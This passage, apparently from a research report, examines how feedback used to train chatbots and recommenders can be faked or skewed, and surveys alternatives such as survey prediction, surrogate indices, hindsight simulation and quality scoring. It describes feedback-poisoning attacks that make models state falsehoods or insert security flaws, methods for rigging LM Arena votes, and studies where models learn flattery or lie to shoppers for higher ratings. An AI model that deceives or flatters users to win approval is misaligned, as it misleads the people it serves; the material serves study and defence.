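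Filters catch some of this. According to Google's *Description of Methodology*, Google combines lists of known robots with checks for unusual activity. It usually removes invalid clicks afterwards without alerting the sender, so that a bot can't learn what triggered the filter. Google also concedes that it is unlikely to catch everything. About 80% of the invalid clicks it identifies are "general invalid traffic", which mostly means simple bots. For invalid video views of a type that normally requires watching for 30 seconds, the share is only 18%. This suggests that simple bots rarely fake a long view, though both figures cover only what Google detected.

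Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested seven social media platforms by buying fake engagement for their own posts. They received more than 100,000 fake likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted 96% of the fake accounts but left about 70% of their engagement in place. After four weeks, 43% of the fake engagement remained on X, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky.

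This delay matters for training because deleting a fake click from the log doesn't undo its effect on a model that has already learned from it. On average, about three-quarters of the fake engagement arrived within 72 hours, and a company such as Cursor can retrain and release a model every five hours.

Estimates of how much advertising traffic is fake vary too widely to be much use. Lunio's average is 8.44%, according to Piracy Monitor's *Invalid ad traffic for 2025 estimated at $63B globally*. Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) gives 20.64% of 105.7 billion impressions. Anura reports 25% to 28% for 2025 and 40% by June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026). The three companies see different traffic, and all of them sell fraud detection, which gives them a commercial interest in high numbers.

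### Poisoned feedback

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few malicious votes can influence a chatbot when mixed with thousands of honest ones. Like any ordinary user, their attacker can write prompts and rate the replies, but can't write the replies or touch the training data. The attacker uses prompts that make the chatbot state a falsehood some of the time, and gives a thumbs-up when it does.

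The researchers simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary preference data and trained small open models, mainly with KTO, the method Williams and colleagues used. When 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious, the main model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the prompts, up from 5%. For false financial news, adding 100 malicious examples to 10,000 honest ones raised the share from 34% to 73%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would miss the problem.

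The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts had no effect on these answers at ordinary volumes of malicious examples, and even 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of them. Insecure programming was an exception, with 60% of the model's solutions containing a chosen security flaw after 200 malicious examples, perhaps because the model could already write the insecure version and training only had to make it more likely. With DPO instead of KTO, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, but it is far below the KTO result.

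The researchers argue that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, because honest votes on other subjects don't counteract the falsehood. This is convincing for obscure subjects that nobody else asks about. On a popular subject, honest users would probably vote the false answer down. The experiments also used at most about 10,000 honest examples, while Meta trained its model of love reactions on a million.

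An attacker has more influence when users rate few replies. If users rate 0.6% of replies, as on Cider Chat, 10,000 ratings come from about 1.7 million replies. A hundred malicious ratings would be 1% of the training data but about 0.006% of all replies. The researchers tested no defences. A developer could limit how many ratings it uses from each account, or discard ratings of replies whose wording the user dictated.

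### Votes on public leaderboards

Votes on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, affect a model's reputation and can influence which version a company releases. The site hides the models' names until people have voted, and turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy, which defeats the anonymity. In a simulated attack based on 1.7 million past votes, moving a top-five model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes.

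Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the attacker also had to send about 206,000 prompts while waiting for that model to appear. Without defences, the attack would have cost about $440, mostly for building the tool that recognises the model. The site already had some defences, and its operators knew of no real attempt at the time.

Requiring a login adds little to this cost, because fake accounts are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of verifying one by text message at $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. If each account could send 100 prompts, 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts, or about $540 at the American price. Requiring a new prompt every time would add more. Huang and colleagues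 estimate that this costs an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, which would bring the total to roughly $450,000. A model's owner could avoid most of that cost by putting a hidden mark in the model's answers.

An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in matchups that don't include it, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on all the votes together. If model B is just above model A, votes for other models over B lower B's score and can let A overtake it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with mid-ranked models in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. With 20,000 rigged votes, the chosen model rose about four places on average when the attacker voted only in its matchups, and about ten when the attacker voted in every matchup.

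Neither team found a complete defence. Statistical tests can flag people whose votes look unusual, but attackers can pass them by following the public ranking on pairs they don't care about. Huang and colleagues found that publishing a slightly altered ranking exposes attackers who copy it, but makes the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted strong past results, and their best attacks still gained at least six places. Bot checks aren't enough either, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) by getting an automated vote past the live site's checks in October 2024.

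Honest votes can distort a ranking too. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) started with about 100,000 votes on 55 models and added real past comparisons in whichever language favored a chosen model. Adding up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th. Every added vote was sincere, so a search for dishonest voters would find nothing. The paper suggests grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight, but develops this only in theory.

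One defence against companies that submit copies of other models to help their own is to give more weight to wins by strong models. In a test, this reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Larger leaderboards are safer, but only in proportion to their size. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, changing fewer than 2% of votes could raise a model two or three places.

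A few votes can also decide which model leads a ranking, even without manipulation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would change rankings most. On one leaderboard, removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Because the researchers chose those two votes for their effect, the result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied.

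### Users who teach the system on purpose

Many users try to influence what a system learns about them without meaning to deceive other people. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants behaved differently depending on what they were told about how a recommender worked. About 47% said they adapted their behaviour in this way in real life, 28% said they didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers.

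Shirali uses a mathematical model of when such steering succeeds. The model has two kinds of item, tempting and worthwhile, and everyone spends longer on the tempting kind. "Conflicted" users get more value from worthwhile items, while "aligned" users get more from tempting ones. As in the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's impulsive side controls how long she stays, but her reflective side controls whether she starts an item. The algorithm is designed to maximize engagement and has to infer her type from which items she starts.

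A conflicted user has to refuse tempting items often enough that showing them produces less engagement, on average, than showing worthwhile ones. If tempting items hold her for ten minutes when she accepts them, and worthwhile items hold her for an average of four, she must accept fewer than 40% of the tempting ones, because 40% of ten minutes is four minutes.

Her success also depends on other users. If enough of them share her tastes and steer in the same way, the algorithm shows worthwhile items from the start and she gives up nothing. If most users are aligned, it starts with a tempting item, and she has to refuse it to reveal her type. Let $r_t$ be the value she gets from a tempting item, $r_w$ the value from a worthwhile one, and $\gamma$ the weight she gives to each item relative to the one before it. Refusing earns her nothing now and $r_w$ every time afterwards, while accepting everything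 earns $r_t$ every time. Refusing is therefore better if

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_w}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_t}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_w}{r_w - r_t}$$

A user's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of items she takes into account. If worthwhile items are worth 5 to her and tempting ones 4, she needs a horizon longer than five items to steer the algorithm. If tempting items are worth only 1, a horizon of 1.25 is enough. Steering takes the most foresight when tempting items are nearly as good as worthwhile ones. A user whose horizon is too short accepts everything, and the algorithm keeps showing her tempting items.

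A small, costly signal makes this easier. Suppose she can press a "not interested" button that costs her $c$ in effort. Aligned users have no reason to press it, so it reveals her type, and she can still accept some of the tempting items. If $\ell$ is the time she spends on a worthwhile item divided by the time she spends on a tempting one, the horizon she needs falls to

$$\frac{r_w - (\ell\, r_t - c)}{r_w - r_t}$$

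With values of 5 and 4, $\ell = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$, this is 3.5 items instead of five.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly represents how each type of user behaves. It also assumes a system that adapts to one person during a session, whereas a generator trained on everyone's logs changes slowly and for all users at once, so one person's refusals gain her almost nothing. Her refusals can also mislead the generator. In one of Shirali's examples, a user wants calm music while working, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she skips those songs and the log doesn't record the context, she will appear to dislike the singer.

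### Who gives feedback at all

Feedback can misrepresent users even if nobody is trying to influence the algorithm. Shirali notes that when people give feedback on some types of content more often than others, an algorithm can accidentally favour certain types.

There is a similar effect when some groups of users give ratings more often than others. Suppose 90,000 people use a chatbot for quick questions and rate 0.2% of their conversations, while 10,000 use it as a companion and rate 5% of theirs. If everyone has one conversation, the first group gives 180 ratings and the second gives 500. A tenth of the users supply almost three-quarters of the ratings, and training on them favours what companion users like.

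A developer could correct for this by giving each rating from the quieter group 25 times as much weight. That works only if the few who rate have similar tastes to the rest of their group. The weighting also helps attackers, because a fake rating that appears to come from the quieter group would count 25 times as much.

### What each signal costs to fake

| Signal | What someone has to do to fake it | Cost to the faker |
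|---|---|---|
| Click | Send an automated request | Almost nothing |
| Dwell time | Keep a page or video open and behave like a viewer | Waiting time, which a machine can spend on many pages at once |
| Return visit | Keep a fake account active for days or weeks | About 10 cents per account on many platforms, plus replacements |
| Purchase | Pay with a working payment method | The price, minus anything the faker gets back |
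| Survey answer | Receive an invitation, then lie | Nothing for the lie, but possibly many accounts to get invited |

Simple counts are cheap to inflate. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 could buy 156,000 views on X. Faking return visits costs slightly more because the accounts have to survive long enough to return. If a platform removes half of its fake accounts within five weeks, someone who wants 100 of them to return after that needs to buy about 200, for $20. These accounts can also inflate a chatbot's retention figures, so return visits don't prove that its users are real.

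Purchases are the hardest of these signals to fake in bulk because each one costs money. This is less of a barrier for sellers who buy their own products, since they get most of the money back. A purchase is also less likely than a click or a skip to be an honest user's deliberate hint to the system, because the user has to pay for it.

Survey respondents can easily lie, so any protection has to come from how the developer chooses them. If the developer invites one account in 1,000 at random, someone who wants to give 100 false answers needs about 100,000 accounts, which would cost $10,000 at 10 cents each. If anyone can answer through a public link, faking an answer is about as easy as faking a click.

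## Training targets closer to what users endorse

Survey answers are hard to fake in bulk if the developer chooses whom to ask, but no developer can ask every user about every reply. Social platforms instead survey a small random sample and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Developers of generative models could use such predictions as a reward. They could also judge replies by their long-run effects, ask for feedback once the consequences are known, score quality directly, or learn from the changes users request.

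### Predicting survey answers

Five of the seven platforms at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys about single items. A typical question is whether a post was worth the user's time. A model learns to predict the answers, and the ranking formula combines these predictions with predicted clicks. A chatbot developer could combine predicted survey answers with helpfulness and safety rewards, as Meta did with love reactions.

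The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounted for about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still be useful. If the correlation were also 0.2 among candidate replies to the same message, sending the best-scoring of 16 would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations (1.77 × 0.2). Chatbot developers may do worse than platforms, because a platform's model can also use people's past behaviour towards a post, while a reward model has to score replies that nobody has seen. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics.

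Inviting users to a survey at random doesn't guarantee representative answers, because satisfied users may be more likely to respond, and weighting by age or country won't correct for that. Surveys also need a lot of traffic. If a developer asks about one conversation in 1,000 and 5% of those asked respond, it needs two billion conversations to collect 100,000 responses.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and on five-point scales most people choose 4 or 5. YouTube once used a scale with one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding", to spread the answers out. A company can also try different wordings until one gives the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues cite claims by former Facebook employees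 that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A chatbot company could just as easily choose a question that gives flattering replies high scores.

Some evidence suggests that survey-based ranking changes what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not all the surveys did, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence about this correlation.

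Ranking changes typically shift broader measures, such as satisfaction and general well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 6,300 respondents per group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot will therefore learn more from asking users about a particular reply or session than about life satisfaction.

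Training on predicted answers rewards anything that makes people answer favourably, including flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic model's replies higher in quality, and a survey straight after the conversation would probably favour flattery too. Asking a week later should help, although fewer people may answer. A cap on reward-model win rates, like the one Meta adopted after version 12, could limit the harm from wrong predictions, but it wouldn't help if flattery really does make people answer more favourably.

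### Waiting for long-run outcomes

Short tests can be misleading because a change's effect on engagement can reverse over time. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, which mostly meant weaker protection against clickbait and pages full of adverts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted one week, which would have been too short to detect either reversal.

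Few developers can wait two years for a result. A common shortcut is a surrogate index, which combines several short-run outcomes to predict a long-run one. Li and colleagues cite work on it by Athey and colleagues. Let $S$ be what a user does in the first week and $Y$ be 1 if the user is still active after six months. The developer uses old data to estimate $h(s)$, the average of $Y$ among users with first-week behaviour $s$, and then compares the averages of $h$ in a new experiment:

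$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{new}} h(S_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{old}} h(S_i), \qquad h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of users who get the new and old versions, and $\hat{\tau}$ is the predicted long-run effect. Suppose 60% of past users who chatted a lot in their first week were still active after six months, compared with 30% of the rest. If a new version raises the share of users who chat a lot in their first week from 40% to 50%, predicted six-month retention rises from 42% to 45%.

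The prediction is valid only if the new version affects retention entirely through the first-week behaviour that the developer measures, and if the old relationship between that behaviour and retention still holds. Both conditions could fail here. If users chat more because they get teasing replies when they try to leave, they may be no more loyal than before, and actual retention may not rise.

Li and colleagues' system for Meta's assistant makes its prediction even earlier, before any user has tried the new model. They break the prediction into three steps, each of which has to hold. The training label, a return within six hours, has to represent the outcome the company cares about. The classifier has to respond to real differences between assistants, and the test prompts have to bring those differences out. Later steps can't correct an error in an earlier one. The system doesn't test whether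 engagement reflects benefit to the user, and by the same reasoning, calibration can't correct for a gap between the two.

The system predicts engagement better than five other evaluators at Meta, which were a mix of AI judges and rule-based checks. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, about 73% of its definite predictions were right, while none of the others exceeded about 45%. The others may have judged quality poorly, or they may have measured good qualities that don't make people come back.

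Li and colleagues also compared A/B results after three days and after seven. In 88% of 286 comparisons, the results agreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or unclear, and no effect that was significant at both points changed direction. This suggests that choosing three days over seven usually makes little difference, but the reversals at Facebook and YouTube took much longer to appear.

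Even if retention were forecast perfectly, users who return out of dependence would still count as successes. Forecasting retention over a longer period may make this worse, since dependence can grow with time.

The surrogate index can also predict outcomes other than retention. $Y$ could be whether a user says, six months later, that the time was well spent, or the user's progress towards a goal such as passing an exam. The calculation is the same, but the developer would first need to collect such outcomes from past users.

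### Feedback after the outcome

The most direct way to get an informed judgement of advice is to ask people after they know how it turned out. But real consequences take time, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which uses simulated consequences instead.

Someone who rates a reply immediately has to guess what will come of it, and the reply can distort that guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts that determine the outcome, and $U(s,z)$ the value she gets once she acts. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate

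$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the user's belief about the facts, which the chatbot can influence. $P$ is the simulator's belief, which the developer can protect by not showing the simulator the conversation. The user's state of mind still matters in both, because it determines what she does.

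Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that one set has 8K and she is 90% sure it does, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An honest reply scores 0 because she buys nothing, so the lie scores higher. A simulator with the correct specifications gives the lie −1. Even a simulator that wrongly assigns a 30% chance to the set having 8K gives the lie −0.4, and the chatbot can't raise that score by lying more persuasively.

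Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise simulated shoppers, diners and students. A larger Llama model simulated the users, their feedback and the outcomes of their choices. Training on immediate feedback steadily raised users' satisfaction but lowered the true value of their choices, which fell below zero in the shopping task. Training on simulated hindsight, meaning feedback given after users saw the simulated outcomes, raised both satisfaction and true value.

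They then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 real people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the assistant about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
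|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have seen little difference between the assistants. This is good evidence that hindsight can reveal what quick ratings miss, and that training a model on hindsight can help even when the hindsight is simulated. But shopping for a specified feature is an easy case, because the result is clear and immediate. The study also covered only ten scenarios, and participants spent no money of their own, so the effect could be quite different for other purchases.

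The scoring also misses some bad advice. Buying nothing is worth zero even if a suitable product was available, and people who bought nothing got no new information before rating the service again. An assistant that talked them out of a good purchase might keep its high rating. Hindsight feedback in real life has the same weakness, since people rarely find out what they missed.

A chatbot could also exploit the simulator's mistakes. It can't change the simulator's assumptions, but it can steer users towards choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly assumes that extended warranties usually pay off, training will reward selling them. Simulation will also be much less reliable for questions such as whether to resign after missing a promotion, because the outcome depends on the user's savings, her manager and the job market. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated,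 multi-stage situations will need other forms of simulation.

Training on users' judgments in hindsight doesn't remove the incentive to change people either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob comes to believe conspiracy theories and would approve of the change afterwards.

### Scoring quality before clicks

A new product may not have enough clicks to learn from, let alone long-run outcomes. In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests questions for users to tap. They note that an earlier system trained on clicks needed more than 20 million records. They also argue that a suggestion can attract clicks even if it contains a false claim or the assistant can't answer it.

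Their system, QualEQS, uses a language model to score each suggestion on three qualities. Answerability is whether the assistant can deal with the question, factuality is whether its assumptions about products are realistic, and information gain is whether it moves the conversation forward. For a set of $k$ suggestions, the reward is

$$R = r_f \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{\text{ans}}(s_i)\, r_{\text{fact}}(s_i)\, r_{\text{info}}(s_i)$$

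where $s_i$ is a suggestion and $r_f$ checks that the output has the right format. Because the scores are multiplied, a suggestion can't make up for a false claim by being interesting. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.08, while their average would be 0.63.

A 4-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate sets of suggestions in which a user had clicked at least one. It then learned from the quality reward through reinforcement learning. Next, the system searched conversations without clicks for those where the quality of its own suggestions varied most, and trained on these hard cases for several rounds. The scoring model added little computation, since it ran on two graphics processors and only during training.

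The share of 500 test queries for which every suggestion passed all three checks rose from 36.7% to 86.1%. The best commercial model in the comparison reached 75.4%. One Qwen model supplied the reward and another did the checking, so QualEQS may partly have learned biases the two models share, though people agreed with the checker on about 90% of sampled suggestions.

Live tests compared QualEQS with a simpler version, also trained with reinforcement learning:

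| Outcome | Change with QualEQS |
|---|---|
| Chat views | +6.8% |
| Number of buyers | +6.2% |
| Number of orders | +8.5% |
| Value of sales | +12.8% |

Sun and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also report no live test against a model trained on clicks, so the results show that better scores on these three qualities were associated with more business, but not that rewarding quality works better than rewarding clicks.

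It isn't clear that shoppers were better off. The figures imply that the average order was about 4% larger. The information-gain score favours suggestions that add a brand, a use or a budget, which could help shoppers find the right product or lead them to a more expensive one. Data on returns would help show which happened. The company also decides what counts as quality. A suggestion to check whether another shop sells the same product for less would help many shoppers, but it could fail on answerability because it falls outside the platform.

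### Corrections and goals from users

Users often say what they want changed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. It found that 26.5% of users' messages repeated a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

One method has a model rewrite the reply in light of the user's correction, then uses the rewrite as the preferred example and the original as the rejected one. The model also receives a "persona", a short summary of what the user seems to like, drawn from earlier conversations, and learns from the pairs through DPO. For requests with no correction, a second method generates 64 replies and has a reward model, which also receives the persona, pick the best and worst.

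An AI judge compared the resulting replies with ChatGPT's original ones, and considered how well they followed the request and suited the user:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Win rate against ChatGPT's original replies |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Replies rewritten without the user's correction | 47.3% |
| Replies rewritten with the correction | 54.9% |
| Reward model without the persona | 48.4% |
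| Reward model with the persona | 52.5% |

Corrections and personas both helped, but about two-thirds of the first method's gain didn't depend on reading the correction. Filtering mattered more, and Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain in this kind of test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, because raw conversations contain harmful, inconsistent and careless feedback.

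The filter makes it harder for users to set the target, because it keeps a correction only if an existing reward model rates the revised reply as better. If that reward model favors long answers, the filter may discard the rewrite for a user who asked for a short one. But without the filter, the model would also learn from corrections that are clear but might be bad for the user, such as a man telling a chatbot to stop suggesting that he see a doctor.

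The original users did not rate the new replies. Ten other people compared replies and preferred the trained models' to the untrained model's in 73% or 74% of cases, depending on the method. They could judge whether a reply answered the request, but not whether it would have helped the user who made it. The persona could also help a model learn which users would reward bad advice. A chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned this from background notes of the same kind.

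Users can also state what they want in advance, but few do on social platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the use of most ranking controls at a few percent at most. The settings people end up with don't cleanly measure what they want either, because defaults have a large effect. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

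The few people who use controls still provide useful information. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would press the "X" on a post, and used its predictions to rank posts. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Participants in the workshop doubted that people would write full sentences to tell a feed what they want. This should be less of an obstacle for chatbots, whose users already write full sentences. Someone could ask a chatbot to help her finish her thesis by June and to stop chatting after eleven at night, and the developer could reward replies that follow these requests.

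There is little evidence yet on training with such goals. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, come fairly close, although they trained no model. They combined users' ratings, a small engagement signal and a score for whether the coach's tools worked, then used logs from seven students to estimate how well different rules for using the tools would have worked. Always using a tool had the highest weighted total, 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one. But it did slightly worse on estimated satisfaction, and also worse on the tool and engagement scores when these were added without weights. The ranking therefore depended on the weights, which counted tool success more heavily for students who knew more about health.

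The average also hid differences between users. Students with low health knowledge but high confidence were estimated to be much less satisfied if the coach always used a tool. There were only seven students across four groups, so this estimate may reflect only one or two people. The tool score measured things like whether a chart had labelled axes, so a coach could get full marks without improving anyone's sleep.

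### What companies say they optimise for

A company can "optimise" for something at several levels, so a statement about what it optimises can be true at one level and false at another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four for social platforms. Applied to a chatbot, they look like this:

| Level | Example | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The weight on predicted thumbs-up | Only what the company publishes |
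| Release decision | The change in daily returns during an A/B test | Company papers and leaks |
| Team goal over 6 to 12 months | More weekly users than a group without the new features | Mostly leaks |
| Company goal | More daily users, more revenue | Public reports and leaks |

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback since the sycophantic update and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. Outsiders can't assess either change because OpenAI didn't explain them. The same day, it introduced break reminders for long sessions, which outsiders can check.

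Two months later, the head of ChatGPT circulated the goal of 5% more daily users. This is a usage goal, though it doesn't contradict the statement about time spent, since OpenAI also said in its August post that it watches how often people return. The public knows about the goal only because employees talked to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company is building ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals", an aim the company calls "healthy engagement".

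OpenAI made a similar promise when it launched its Sora video app in 2025. It said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed", had designed the app for creating videos rather than watching them, and would regularly ask users about their well-being. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (3 February 2026) adds that the ranking favoured "creativity and active participation". The signals it lists include views, likes, comments and remixes, as well as requests to see less of something. Most of these are engagement signals, so the feed differed from an ordinary one in how it weighted them, and the page doesn't give the weights. Until OpenAI closed the app in April 2026, users could tell the feed what they wanted and see whether it responded.

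OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, has the firmest wording: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It also promises that ads won't influence answers. The company planned to start by showing ads below answers to American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By May it was preparing to extend the trial to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT*, the Thai version of its page on the tests.

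*OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users can trust answers from a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models to do this. Researchers could test part of the claim by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. This test wouldn't show whether revenue had influenced the choice of a model that everyone uses, because both accounts would get the same answers.

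A developer that doesn't optimise for time spent can still optimise for how many people come back. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that weekly and daily users continue to reach "all-time highs".

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It covers the general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Outsiders can compare such a document with how the covered models behave, but they can't tell from behaviour which user signals went into training. A model that avoids flattery in a test may still have been trained on return visits.

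Meta's technical papers are more specific than any of these statements. They name engagement breadth and depth as the measures for its AI characters, and Li and colleagues describe using predicted engagement to choose which versions of Meta's assistant to test. But the papers omit the formula's weights and most of its inputs, so outsiders still can't work out which kinds of reply the system favours.
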